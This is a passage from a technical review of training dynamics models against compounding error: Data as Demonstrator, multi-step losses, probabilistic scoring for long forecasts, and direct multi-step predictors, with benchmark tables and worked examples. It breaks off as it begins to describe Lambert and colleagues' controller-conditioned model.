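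The most demanding condition is that $\epsilon_N$ has to be small, since it includes the error on the corrections as well as the ordinary one-step error. In the example above, even the true rule $f(s) = 0.9s$ fits the corrections badly, because it sends 0.95 to 0.855 when the target is 0.81. If a second recording started at 0.95, it would contain the pair (0.95, 0.855), and no function could fit both targets. Venkatraman acknowledges that DaD can fail because of such conflicts. Longer rollouts can also produce harder corrections, so $\epsilon_N$ may itself rise with the horizon. "Linear in the horizon" is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the model fits the corrections, and in a random system even a perfect model may fit them poorly, as in the coin example.

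### From pendulums to burning logs

The benchmarks in Venkatraman's thesis include three simulated systems and five video scenes. The pendulum and cart-pole datasets each have 1,000 trajectories of 30 steps. The simulated helicopter's state has 21 numbers. A controller tries to keep the helicopter hovering, but the model doesn't receive the controller's actions and has to infer their effect. The team took the scenes, such as a waving flag and a fire, from online videos, compressed the images to fewer numbers, and cut the videos into sequences of 16 to 26 frames.

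DaD ran on top of either a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, or kernel regression approximated with random Fourier features. The errors below are root-mean-square values on held-out trajectories, as a percentage of the size of the recorded signal. They are rounded, so the gains can differ slightly from those calculated from the errors shown.

| Task | Kernel regression, one-step → DaD | Gain | Random forest, one-step → DaD | Gain |
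|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 6.0 → 3.3 | 44.7% | – | – |
| Cart-pole | 19.7 → 8.5 | 57.1% | 18.2 → 11.9 | 34.7% |
| Helicopter | 44.2 → 25.3 | 42.8% | 33.9 → 33.8 | 0.33% |
| Flag | 80.7 → 67.2 | 16.7% | 86.3 → 29.4 | 66.0% |
| Beach | 48.0 → 38.4 | 20.0% | 88.8 → 21.5 | 75.8% |
| Fireplace | 92.8 → 81.4 | 12.3% | 97.3 → 91.2 | 6.23% |
| Pumpjack | 18.6 → 15.4 | 17.0% | – | – |
| Wind farm | 39.8 → 38.8 | 2.57% | – | – |

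DaD lowered the error in all thirteen comparisons, by between 0.33% and 75.8%. The size of the reduction depended on the model as well as the task. On the helicopter, DaD cut the kernel model's error by almost half but barely changed the random forest's, while on the flag and beach videos the forest improved far more. Before DaD, the one-step forests for those videos were little better than always predicting zero, with errors of 86 and 89 on a scale where always predicting zero scores 100.

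The fireplace result looks less impressive by the same measure, since DaD's errors of 81 and 91 are not far below 100. DaD did produce a visibly crisper fire, whereas with one-step training the predicted flames faded into the dataset's average image by the middle of the rollout. The wind farm scene is repetitive, and Venkatraman thinks the one-step model had already learned most of what there was to learn, apart from details like the clouds.

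The multi-step error sometimes rose from one round to the next before it fell again. The one-step training loss on the growing dataset rose at first, because the corrections make the regression harder, and levelled off once the model's rollouts stopped changing much. Anyone who watched only this loss might have stopped too early.

### The slot car

The slot-car model from the discussion of error growth shows what DaD can do when one-step training produces an unstable model. Venkatraman and colleagues first fitted a linear model by subspace identification, a standard method for systems with a hidden state. DaD then retrained only the matrix that carries the hidden state from one step to the next. They left the matrix for the control inputs alone, because those inputs come from the recording and don't drift. On the first of two recorded runs, the results were:

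| | Subspace identification | With DaD |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 1.0122 | 0.9986 |
| What it does to an error over 50 steps | multiplies it by 1.8 | multiplies it by 0.93 |
| What it does to an error over 300 steps | multiplies it by 38 | multiplies it by 0.66 |
| RMSE over a 50-step horizon | 0.0125 | 0.0120 |
| RMSE over a 300-step horizon | 0.5406 | 0.0293 |

The two eigenvalues differ by just over 1%, and the models are almost equally accurate over 50 steps. Over 300 steps, the first model's error is 18 times the second's. The car's position on the track ranges from 0 to 1, so a constant prediction of 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. The unstable model's error exceeded that.

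Such a large improvement is probably not typical. On the second run, DaD lowered the 300-step error from 0.0087 to 0.0079, and the original model was better at some horizons. For a simulated cart and pole, DaD lowered the error by about a quarter, from 222.9 to 165.4.

### Why DaD throws some corrections away

An unstable first model can also break the method. Suppose the recording of the shrinking quantity lasts 30 steps and the first model has a slope of 1.1. By step 29 its rollout has reached 15.9, while the recorded target for the next step is 0.04. Least squares weights each pair by the square of its input, so a handful of such pairs outweighs all the others. The refitted slope is 0.019, so the new model predicts that the quantity vanishes almost at once. Later rounds can't repair this, because the new rollouts stay close to zero and pairs with tiny inputs carry almost no weight. After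 fifty more rounds the slope would still be 0.019.

For weak learners and long horizons, Venkatraman recommends discarding corrections from points late in a rollout where the model's predictions are far from the recording, reasoning that the final model shouldn't reach such states anyway. If we keep only the first five corrections from each rollout in the example, the slope is 0.63 after one round, then 0.68 and 0.72. The model is still poor, but it is improving. However, the guarantee doesn't account for the missing pairs, and the threshold is another setting to tune. Venkatraman also suggests starting rollouts from later points in each recording, which produces more corrections from the same data.

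### Adding actions

The original DaD has no actions, so it can forecast a system but not help to control one. Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control*, extended it to controlled robots. Each pair now has the predicted state and the recorded action as its input:

$$\big((\hat s_t, a_t),\; s_{t+1}\big).$$

Data as Demonstrator pairs each predicted state with the recorded action rather than the action the control policy would choose in that state. The policy will act on real states once it runs on the robot, and the recorded next state is a sensible target only for the action that led to it.

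This version of DaD runs inside DAgger for models, the loop of planning, collecting data and refitting that H-DAgger-MC also builds on. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification*, prove that this loop leads to a near-optimal policy even when no model in the class matches the real system, provided that some model achieves low training error and the data include good exploration. The loop collects real data in states that the policies reach. DaD changes only the fitting step, where it adds corrections for states that only the model's rollouts reach.

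The team used trajectories shorter than the control task, partly to limit use of the robot and partly because DaD can give up some one-step accuracy to improve multi-step accuracy. That loss can matter early in a control task, when one bad action may be enough to crash a helicopter, even if the model is accurate twenty steps later.

They compared the loop with and without DaD on four tasks:

| Task | Effect of adding DaD |
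|---|---|
| Swinging up a simulated pole on a cart | Lower cost, but a smaller advantage with noisy motors |
| Hovering a simulated helicopter from up to 10 metres away | Much lower cost |
| Driving a wheeled robot to a target with precomputed commands | Clearly lower cost |
| Moving a seven-joint Baxter arm to a target position | Slightly lower cost |

The contrast between the two real robots makes sense because the wheeled robot executed a whole sequence of commands without feedback, so it depended entirely on the rollout, while the arm's controller could react to the measured state at every step. Venkatraman also cites the arm's noisy motors and a task that was fairly easy with a motor at every joint. Noise weakens the corrections because the same commands no longer lead to the same trajectory. The results come from three trials with the wheeled robot and five on each other task, with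 costs scaled to the highest one observed, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

In the helicopter experiments, DaD's benefit also depended on the real data it had to work with. When the exploration data came from random actions, the loop without DaD often failed to find a stable policy, while the loop with DaD found one. Without any exploration data, DaD made no significant difference. Corrections can teach a model to return to the recorded trajectories, but they contain no new information about how the system behaves elsewhere.

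### DaD and hallucinated replay

With actions added, DaD closely resembles hallucinated replay, and Talvitie himself describes the two as similar. They differ mostly in how they generate and use the training pairs. DaD usually feeds back single best predictions instead of samples, rolls out whole trajectories instead of replacing single observations, and trains a complete model before it generates the next batch. It also keeps corrections for earlier models' mistakes, even though a later model may no longer make them.

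Talvitie bounds the error in a plan's predicted value, and his full algorithm uses a separate model for every depth of the rollout. DaD's theorem covers a single model used at every step, but it bounds only the model's prediction error. It also doesn't rule out a feedback loop in which bad rollouts produce bad training data. If that happens, $\epsilon_N$ is large, and the bound still holds but is too loose to be useful.

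In both methods, the learner treats the self-generated inputs as fixed data. Neither method requires differentiating through the rollout, unlike what is usual for multi-step losses, so DaD could work with random forests.

### The same pairs in 2025 and 2026

Somalwar and colleagues still cite DaD in 2026 as a remedy for model classes that don't match the system, and credit it with better results in practice. They leave DaD out of their comparison, so their results don't show how it would perform against direct multi-step prediction.

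Vehicle crash simulation suits this kind of training because the recorded continuation is the only correct one. *A graph neural network surrogate model for mesh-based crashworthiness prediction* (2025) tests scheduled sampling, which Venkatraman considers very similar to DaD, on a network that predicts how body panels deform. Over 12 steps, the error grew more slowly than with teacher forcing. It was lowest when the network received its own predictions throughout training, although the same approach had ruined the image captions in 2015.

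Image models now use the same pairs on a larger scale. *Scaling Unified Multimodal Models to Long-Horizon Interleaved Generation* (2026) follows a schedule much like DaD's. It generates rollouts in advance in two rounds, covering 5,721 and 7,522 illustrated stories. The model's own pictures replace some of the earlier ones in each story, and the original next picture remains the target. The first two ordinary story pictures are never replaced, so that the model has a reliable start. For robots, *RAP-WAM* (2026) has a model predict a short stretch of video and actions, then uses the last predicted frame as the start of the next stretch. The targets are the recorded frames and actions of that next stretch.

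A less encouraging case is *BASE* (2026), which animates talking avatars from speech. The developers rolled their model out for one or two seconds and trained it to continue with the recorded motion. The avatars became sluggish. In one version, their speed relative to the recorded speakers fell from 0.85 to between 0.69 and 0.83, and in another from 1.01 to between 0.87 and 0.94. *BASE* attributes this to a mismatch, also seen in video models, between a drifted history and its recorded continuation. The model averages over incompatible continuations and learns to move less. The developers also had to shift the recorded motion to meet the predicted one and fade out the shift over 60 frames, because a shorter fade taught the avatar to jump.

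The first version still improved slightly on a measure of how far the gestures are from real ones, from 0.651 to 0.624 (lower is better), but the second worsened from 0.355 to 0.411. These were small tests with one random seed. The developers got better results by distorting recorded histories to imitate drift, which brought the distance down from 0.538 to 0.463 and kept the speed close to normal.

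In *BAgger*, Po, Chan and colleagues (2025) avoid the mismatch by making corrections from the model's own output instead of the recorded continuation. Their video model starts from real footage and generates a clip that gradually degrades. Played backwards, the clip shows a smooth recovery from the model's own mistakes to clean frames. Each round, they add 27,000 reversed clips, labelled as reversed in the text prompt, to 55,000 real ones and retrain the model. The degraded opening frames serve only as input, so the model doesn't learn to imitate them. After retraining, the model's videos stay stable for longer.

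The trick relies on reversed video still being plausible. That is a reasonable assumption for a person walking but a poor one for a dynamics model. For example, a puck that slows down through friction would speed up by itself in the reversed clip.

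## When does training on a multi-step loss help?

Data as Demonstrator and hallucinated replay change the training data but keep the one-step loss. A multi-step loss instead rolls the model out during training and compares the whole rollout with the recording. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, write it as

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j\, \|\hat s_{t+j} - s_{t+j}\|^2, \qquad \hat s_{t+j} = \hat f_\theta(\hat s_{t+j-1}, a_{t+j-1}), \qquad \hat s_t = s_t.$$

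Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $h$ is the horizon of the loss, and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. With $h = 1$ this is ordinary one-step training. With a larger $h$, the model still predicts one step at a time, and a planner uses it in the same way.

The difference from data augmentation lies in the gradient, which tells the optimiser how to change each parameter to lower the loss. For the second state of a rollout, leaving out the actions,

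$$\frac{d\hat s_2}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial \theta}(\hat s_1)}_{\text{through the second prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial s}(\hat s_1)\,\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial \theta}(s_0)}_{\text{through the first prediction}}.$$

Data as Demonstrator and hallucinated replay keep only the first term because they treat $\hat s_1$ as fixed data. They can train a model to recover from a poor first prediction. A multi-step loss can also change the first prediction so that the second is more accurate.

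*Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of training networks to simulate fluids and other physical systems: on single steps, on rollouts without gradients through earlier predictions, and on rollouts with the full gradient. The full gradient gave the most accurate networks, but rollouts without it came close. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on the network's own predictions. This is useful to engineers whose networks correct a conventional solver's output at each step, since most such solvers can't supply gradients.

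### What the longer loss costs

A multi-step loss can turn an easy fit into a hard one even for a linear model. Benechehab and colleagues use the system $s_{t+1} = 0.78\,s_t$, a model with a single coefficient $\theta$, and a two-step loss. If the rollout starts from 1 and there is no noise, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \alpha\,(\theta - 0.78)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(\theta^2 - 0.6084)^2.$$

The one-step part has a single minimum. The two-step part has two equally good minima, at 0.78 and −0.78, because both numbers have the same square. If the one-step part has less than about 23% of the weight, the total loss also has a local minimum at a negative value, which is near −0.70 when $\alpha = 0.1$. An optimiser that starts from a negative value can settle there, producing a model that flips the sign of the state at every step but is nearly right after two steps.

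Over longer rollouts, the gradient contains products of the factors $\partial \hat f/\partial s$, one for each step between a prediction and the later error it influences. These factors also determine how the model carries old errors forward. If each factor is 1.1, the product of 50 is 117, so distant errors dominate the update. If each is 0.9, the product is 0.005, and distant errors provide almost no training signal for early predictions. *Improving Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Simulators via Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2025) attributes the limited benefit of long losses in standard graph networks to such vanishing gradients, and proposes a network that preserves signals over time.

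In a chaotic system, the products grow without limit as the horizon grows, even if the model is accurate. List and colleagues' main test case is a chaotic equation in which small differences grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 12 steps. An untrained network can also behave chaotically, whatever system it is meant to imitate, so training commonly starts with one-step predictions and moves to longer rollouts later. Cutting the gradient prevents this growth but makes the gradient wrong. List and colleagues estimate that the missing part grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

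Computing time also grows, since the model has to run $h$ times in sequence for each update. *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026), on robot control, avoids these problems. It keeps the one-step loss, because gradients through rollouts are much noisier, but saves the version of the model with the lowest rollout error on held-out data. This precaution takes little extra computation, though it can only choose among models that one-step training produces.

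### Two noisy readings of one coefficient

The simplest case in which a multi-step loss helps has one unknown number and noisy sensors. Suppose $s_{t+1} = \theta s_t$, we know the starting state $x$ exactly, and each later reading has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Benechehab and colleagues compare two estimates of $\theta$. The first divides the reading after one step by $x$, and the second takes the square root of the reading after two steps divided by $x$:

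$$\hat\theta_1 = \theta + \frac{\varepsilon_1}{x}, \qquad \hat\theta_2 = \sqrt{\theta^2 + \frac{\varepsilon_2}{x}}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}\hat\theta_1 = \frac{\sigma^2}{x^2}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}\hat\theta_2 \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{4\theta^2 x^2}.$$

The $4\theta^2$ is the square of $2\theta$, the derivative of $\theta^2$. When $|\theta| > 1/2$, the second reading is more sensitive to $\theta$ than the first, so the same noise causes less error in the estimate of $\theta$. When $|\theta| < 1/2$, the second reading is less sensitive because the signal has faded too much by the second step.

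The square root also introduces a bias, since a negative error in the reading lowers the estimate by more than an equal positive error raises it. To the next order of approximation, the estimate is too low by $\sigma^2/(8\theta^3x^2)$ on average. With $x = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the formulas give:

| True $\theta$ | Typical error, one-step | Typical error, two-step | Bias, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
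| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.05 |

The second row is only a rough guide. With $\theta = 0.3$ the true two-step value is 0.09, so noise makes the reading negative 18% of the time, and a negative reading has no real square root.

Using both readings gives a more accurate estimate than using either alone. If the noise is Gaussian, giving the two steps equal weight is the same as maximum likelihood, and the variance falls to about $\sigma^2/((1+4\theta^2)x^2)$. For $\theta = 0.9$, the typical error is 0.05, half that of the one-step estimate. In simulations, Benechehab and colleagues likewise found that equal weights reduced the variance without noticeable bias.

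### Better forecasts, but not always better plans

Benechehab and colleagues then trained neural networks on eight datasets from three simulated systems, including cart-pole, and added noise to the observations of up to 5% of each variable's range. They used losses of 2, 3, 4 and 10 steps, weighted the error at step $j$ in proportion to $\beta^j$, and chose $\beta$ by validation. When the observations were noisy, the multi-step loss clearly improved predictions over the next 50 steps on most datasets, and on most of those datasets the improvement grew with the noise.

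The best weights were far from equal. For the ten-step loss, the chosen $\beta$ averaged about 0.5, which gives the first three steps nearly nine tenths of the weight. A nominal ten-step loss can therefore depend mostly on the first few steps. For the shorter losses, $\beta$ tended to increase with the noise level, giving later steps more weight.

The better predictions did little to improve control. On a cart-pole dataset without noise, policies trained in models with two-step and four-step losses earned slightly more reward than those from a one-step model, but a ten-step loss did not help. With noise, every policy did much worse, and the multi-step models selected for their predictions had no advantage. Even tuning the weights directly for reward brought only a marginal gain.

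In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) had also found that better prediction did not always mean better planning. They trained models on recordings from five simulated systems and used them for model predictive control, with plans of 19 to 125 steps. Losses of three to five steps generally worked best, and made the largest difference for a finger spinning an object and a cup catching a ball. Much longer losses further reduced the prediction error over half a second but also lowered the reward on these two tasks. No model was good enough to control a simulated humanoid.

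A one-step loss also produced usable models. Networks that predicted a probability distribution did about as well with it, provided that Lutter and colleagues trained several of them and added noise to their inputs. Gradually lengthening the rollouts, as List and colleagues recommend, lowered the reward in these experiments. These results don't settle when a multi-step loss should help.

### When the model sees the whole state

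Somalwar and colleagues gave the clearest answer in March 2026, for linear systems. They compare three ways to forecast $H$ steps:

- a one-step model, fitted with a one-step loss and rolled out;
- the same kind of model, fitted with a multi-step loss;
- a direct multi-step predictor, with separate coefficients for every step ahead.

When the model sees the full state, the excess error of all three methods over the best possible forecast shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of recorded steps $N$ grows. Somalwar and colleagues prove that the constant of proportionality is never larger for the one-step model than for the model trained on a multi-step loss, and never larger for the multi-step loss than for the direct predictor.

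The system $s_{t+1} = a s_t + w_t$, with random disturbances $w_t$, shows the size of the effect. For a forecast two steps ahead, their formulas give an excess squared error, in units of the noise variance divided by $N$, of

$$4a^2 \;\text{ for the one-step model}, \qquad 1 + 3a^2 \;\text{ for the direct predictor}.$$

At $a = 0.5$ this is 1 compared with 1.75, and at $a = 0.9$ it is 3.24 compared with 3.43. The gap is $1 - a^2$, which shrinks to zero as $a$ approaches 1. In systems with several state variables the gap can persist, because some directions may fade quickly while others barely fade.

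The one-step model has two advantages over a direct predictor. Its training targets contain only one step's disturbance, whereas a target several steps ahead contains all the disturbances along the way. Its estimate of $a$ also determines the two-step coefficient, $a^2$, which a direct predictor has to learn separately. Training the one-step model on a multi-step loss keeps the second advantage but loses the first.

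With Gaussian disturbances, one-step least squares already extracts all the information in the recording about the dynamics, so a multi-step loss can't extract more. The example with two noisy readings differs because the noise was in the sensors and the intermediate state was never visible.

### When part of the state is hidden

Sensor noise makes a one-step model's rollouts inaccurate even when the true system is linear. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.9, and a fifth of the variance of each reading is noise. The best prediction of the next reading multiplies the current one by $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, because only four fifths of its variance is signal. A one-step fit learns this number correctly. The best forecast five steps ahead is $0.9^5 \times 0.8 = 0.47$ times the current reading, but the rollout gives $0.72^5 = 0.19$ because it discounts for noise at every step, although only the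 first input was noisy.

A hidden variable can cause the opposite mistake. In one of Somalwar and colleagues' examples, the state has two parts and the sensor shows only the first, $p$, with some noise:

$$p_{t+1} = 0.9\,p_t + q_t + w_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = 0.9\,q_t + w'_t, \qquad y_t = p_t + v_t.$$

The three noise terms each have a variance of 1. Disturbances in this system eventually shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step, but a one-step model fitted to $y$ learns a coefficient of 0.99, however much data it has. When $p$ is high, the hidden $q$ is usually positive too and holds $p$ up, so $y hardly$ falls over one step. The fitted coefficient includes this effect of $q$, so a rollout applies it at every step, long after the effect would have faded.

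The table gives the expected squared error as a share of the variance of $y$, so always predicting zero scores 1. The multi-step loss weights steps 1 to 20 equally, and the best single coefficient for those steps is about 0.96.

| Steps ahead | One-step model | Multi-step loss | Direct predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

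After 20 steps, the one-step model predicts less accurately than a constant would. The true coefficient for that horizon is 0.37, but the rollout uses about 0.80, which is the learned coefficient (0.989 before rounding) raised to the 20th power. The multi-step loss removes most of this error by fitting the first few steps slightly less well.

With unlimited data, the direct predictor's error over the whole horizon is never higher than that of a model trained on a multi-step loss, and that model's error is never higher than the one-step model's. The direct predictor can have any coefficient for each step. The other two models have a single one-step coefficient, which is raised to the power h to predict h steps ahead. Training on a multi-step loss sets that coefficient to minimize error over the whole horizon, while one-step training ignores the error at later steps.

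With limited data, the one-step model and the multi-step loss still have the advantage of fewer parameters. Another solution is to give the one-step model more past readings, from which it can infer the hidden part. This is probably why economists' iterated forecasts often beat direct ones when the models used more months of past data.

Somalwar and colleagues also tested a small nonlinear system with 300 recorded steps, over horizons of 5 to 25. The one-step model was the most accurate when all the relevant quantities were observed, but the ranking reversed when only one noisy reading was available. The test is weak evidence about neural networks because the predictors were linear functions of hand-chosen features that describe this system exactly.

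### What happens in closed loop

A planner observes the real system again after each action, so more accurate forecasts don't necessarily lead to better control. Somalwar and colleagues used the three kinds of predictor for model predictive control with a horizon of 20 steps. When the full state was visible, the controller based on the one-step model approached optimal performance fastest, in line with a theorem they prove for long planning horizons. Unexpectedly, the direct predictor led to better control than the model trained on the multi-step loss, even though its forecasts were less accurate.

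When the system had a hidden state, whether the controller was stable depended on the predictor. The test system has two decay rates, one of them fixed at 0.75. When the other was 0.6, the one-step model needed more data to give a stable controller than the model trained on the multi-step loss. When both were 0.75, only the direct predictor gave a stable controller. Both rates are below 1, so the system is stable without control, and the controllers from the other two models made it unstable.

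Somalwar and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a more accurate predictor is more likely to give a controller close to the ideal one, which is stable. Second, the motions that fade most slowly dominate errors many steps ahead, so a multi-step loss puts more weight on the motions that matter most for stability. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, prove a related result for linear models that compress the state, in which a loss over enough steps retains the unstable motions that a one-step loss can miss.

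### Why the experiments disagree

The linear results explain much of the conflicting evidence. Benechehab and colleagues saw the clearest gains from a multi-step loss when observations were noisy, the case in which theory predicts that a one-step model is biased. Without noise, their simulators showed the full state, and there was less to gain.

A comparison from November 2026 fits the same pattern. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, trained one type of probabilistic network with several losses and changed nothing else. The losses differed in whether the model predicted each step from the recorded state or along its own rollout, and in whether predictions were scored with the usual likelihood or the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Like the likelihood, CRPS grades the whole predicted distribution, but it penalises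 large errors less severely.

On simulated systems that showed their full state, CRPS with recorded inputs did well throughout, and was the best loss overall on the system they studied most closely. On data from the Mini Wheelbot, a real unicycle robot that balances itself, losses along 40-step rollouts did far better at long range:

| Training loss | Squared error, 1 step | Distance from recording at step 100 | Training time |
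|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, single recorded steps | 0.005 | 0.371 | 1.4 min |
| CRPS, recorded inputs | 0.005 | 0.200 | 2.0 min |
| Likelihood, own rollouts | 0.010 | 0.031 | 3.9 min |
| CRPS, own rollouts | 0.010 | 0.021 | 3.9 min |

Rollout training doubled the one-step error and cut the error at step 100 by a factor of up to 18. Brunzema and colleagues point out that the robot's sensor readings probably don't contain its full state, and that its noise probably isn't Gaussian. The extra training time was modest. (The errors are medians over many test segments.)

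On all the chaotic systems, the likelihood-based rollout loss produced infinite or undefined gradients. The likelihood's gradient grows in proportion to the error, so one very wrong prediction late in a rollout can dominate an update. The gradient of the CRPS with respect to the predicted value always stays between −1 and 1. Multiplication along the rollout can still enlarge this gradient, but training with the CRPS remained stable in these tests.

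Hidden state can't fully explain why a multi-step loss helps, because it also helped in Lutter and colleagues' simulators, which were fully observed apart from the walking robots' position in the world. The linear theory leaves out the extra error a neural network can make on unfamiliar inputs, even if it fits every recorded state. Lutter and colleagues note that their recorded states lie on a thin surface, much like the pendulum's circle. Rollout training exposes the network to inputs away from that surface. Adding noise to the inputs does something similar, which may be why it worked as a substitute.

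So we can't tell from a lower rollout error which of the two problems multi-step training solved. This matters in practice because a longer history of readings can help with hidden state but won't by itself teach a model to recover from its own errors.

Multi-step training also can't rescue every network. Singh trained three alternatives to the Robotic World Model's recurrent network on the same robot data. These are their normalised errors over 368 steps:

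| Network | One-step targets | Own rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic World Model | 3.8 | 0.54 |
| Simple feedforward network | 110 | 1.4 |
| Transformer | 13 | 2.0 |
| Recurrent state-space model | 5.4 | 9.3 |

The values 110, 13 and 9.3 come from rollouts that diverged, so only their direction is meaningful. Two of the three alternatives improved with rollout training, but none did better than always predicting the average state, which scores 0.94. Singh didn't tune them, and suspects that he may have caused the recurrent state-space model's failure himself. The Robotic World Model was trained on rollouts of only eight steps, but its advantage over one-step training was smallest within those eight steps and grew beyond them.

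### Why long forecasts go blurry

A multi-step loss with squared error favors predicting the average of all possible futures, which may not resemble any of them. Take the coin from the discussion of hallucinated replay, with tails as 0 and heads as 1. A model that predicts a single number and starts before the flip does best by predicting 0.5 at every step. It doesn't wrongly learn that a settled coin turns over, because it feeds back an average rather than a random side, but its predictions never settle on heads or tails.

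The same happens to any detail that becomes unpredictable within the loss horizon. If a storm may be in either of two places three days from now, predicting two half-strength storms gives a lower expected squared error than predicting one full-strength storm that may be in the wrong place. One-step training causes much less of this averaging, because little is uncertain a few hours ahead.

Feeding averages back into the model creates another problem. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) stresses that composing one-step averages doesn't give the two-step average when the dynamics are nonlinear. In the earlier squaring example, a one-step model predicts 1 and then 1, but the correct two-step average is 1.25. A two-step loss can correct this by teaching the model that 1 leads to 1.25, which is false for the real system. This does no harm if the real value is never 1.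 Otherwise, the model has to trade off accuracy on real states against accuracy on averages that look like them.

This may explain a negative result for simulated flows. In *Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion* (2026), training on the model's own rollouts helped little or not at all. For a turbulent flow, it made the first ten steps less accurate from every starting condition tested, and made little difference once the forecasts no longer resembled the true flow. The paper suggests that the network can't distinguish real input states from averages. The training did not pass gradients through the fed-back states, so it tested only the effect of self-generated inputs.

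GraphCast, a global weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, shows the trade-off on a large scale. It predicts the weather in steps of six hours. Its developers first trained it on single steps for about 300,000 updates, then lengthened the rollout from 2 steps to 12, or three days, over another 11,000 updates. Most of the computation therefore went into fast one-step updates, and the slower rollouts were used only once the model was already accurate. Training on longer rollouts improved forecasts several days ahead but made those for the first days somewhat less accurate. The forecasts also become smoother at longer lead times, because GraphCast is trained to minimise squared error.

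Newer weather models generate many possible futures instead of one average. GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model, draws each 12-hour step at random from a learned distribution, so each forecast stays sharp and the spread between forecasts expresses the uncertainty. AIFS ENS, which the European weather centre ECMWF made operational in 2025, instead trains on a form of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

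The coin shows why this score discourages blurring. For a forecast that produces random samples, the CRPS is the average distance between a sample and the real outcome, minus half the average distance between two samples. Lower is better:

| Forecast | Expected squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Squared error is lower for a model whose simulated coin lands half heads, while the CRPS is lower for one whose coin lands on either heads or tails. However, training on the CRPS doesn't guarantee well-calibrated forecasts in practice. In Brunzema and colleagues' tests, CRPS training along rollouts gave accurate trajectories, but on several systems the real outcome fell within the predicted range less often than with a competing multi-step loss.

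## Can a model avoid feedback by predicting several steps at once?

A direct multi-step predictor is designed to avoid feedback by predicting a later state from a real one in a single calculation, whereas a multi-step loss trains a model to handle feedback. The later state also depends on the actions the agent takes in between, and the designs differ mainly in how they account for those actions.

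### A separate model for each horizon

The most literal design gives the model a list of the actions. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, train $H$ separate functions. The function for horizon $k$ takes the present state and the next $k$ actions, and outputs the state $k$ steps later:

$$\hat s_{t+k} = \hat f_k(s_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, H.$$

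Its training loss is $\|\hat s_{t+k} - s_{t+k}\|_1$, the sum of the absolute errors in all the state variables, averaged over the recordings.

A policy complicates this because it picks each action from the current state, so the rollout alternates between model and policy. First $\hat f_1$ predicts the next state, and the policy picks a second action from that prediction. Then $\hat f_2$ starts again from the original real state, with both actions as input, and so on. A prediction error can still change which action the policy picks, but no dynamics function receives a predicted state as input.

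To compare this with a one-step model, Asadi and colleagues bound the error in the total reward over $H$ steps. Let $K_R$ be the most the reward can change per unit of distance, $e_1$ the average one-step error, and $e_k$ the average error of $\hat f_k$. If $e_1$ is the same throughout the trajectory, the bounds are

$$K_R \sum_{k=1}^{H-1} (H-k)\,e_1 \;\text{ for the one-step model}, \qquad K_R \sum_{k=1}^{H-1} e_k \;\text{ for the direct models}.$$

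For $H = 8$, the first sum is $28e_1$. The second is $7e_1$ if the error is the same at every horizon. If the error instead grows in proportion to the horizon, the second sum is $e_1 + 2e_1 + \dots + 7e_1$, which is also $28e_1$, so the direct models have no advantage. Another theorem in the paper favours the direct models, but it assumes the same training error at every horizon. Its proof also assumes that the policy acts the same way in the real and predicted states, which excludes the only way errors can still feed back, through the policy's actions.

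In experiments on cart-pole, Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) and Lunar Lander, with horizons of up to 8 steps, agents using the direct models learned as well as or better than agents using one-step rollouts. On Lunar Lander, the direct models were also more accurate at longer horizons.

Training $H$ functions takes $H$ times the computation, though the total running time less than doubled. The bigger problem is that the functions have more to learn from the same recordings. Even with only two possible actions, there are 256 different sequences of eight actions, and a recording contains few of them. A one-step model has to learn each action's effect only once, which partly explains why direct predictors needed more data in Somalwar and colleagues' comparison when the full state was visible.

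Nothing keeps the separate functions consistent with one another, either. For example, $\hat f_5$ could put a cart at 1.0 metres and $\hat f_6$ at 1.4 metres, even though the cart can't move more than 0.1 metres in a step. Asadi and colleagues note that the functions can be combined in $2^{H-1}$ ways to reach horizon $H$. Eight steps can be one jump of eight, a jump of three and then one of five, or any of 126 other combinations, and each may give a different answer. On Acrobot, they found that averaging over several randomly chosen combinations was more accurate than using either the eight-step function or eight single steps. However, averaging reintroduces feedback, because every combination except the single jump uses predicted states as inputs.

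Predicting several steps at once doesn't make random events predictable. In a small Pac-Man-like game with a randomly moving ghost, a deterministic model predicted that the ghost would stay where it was, because that position was the average of the ghost's possible moves. Asadi and colleagues got better results with a version that learns several possible outcomes for each horizon.

### Describing the controller instead of the actions

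A list of actions gets longer with the horizon, but the rule that generates them may be short. Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the model the controller's parameters $\theta_\pi$ and a time index $h$:

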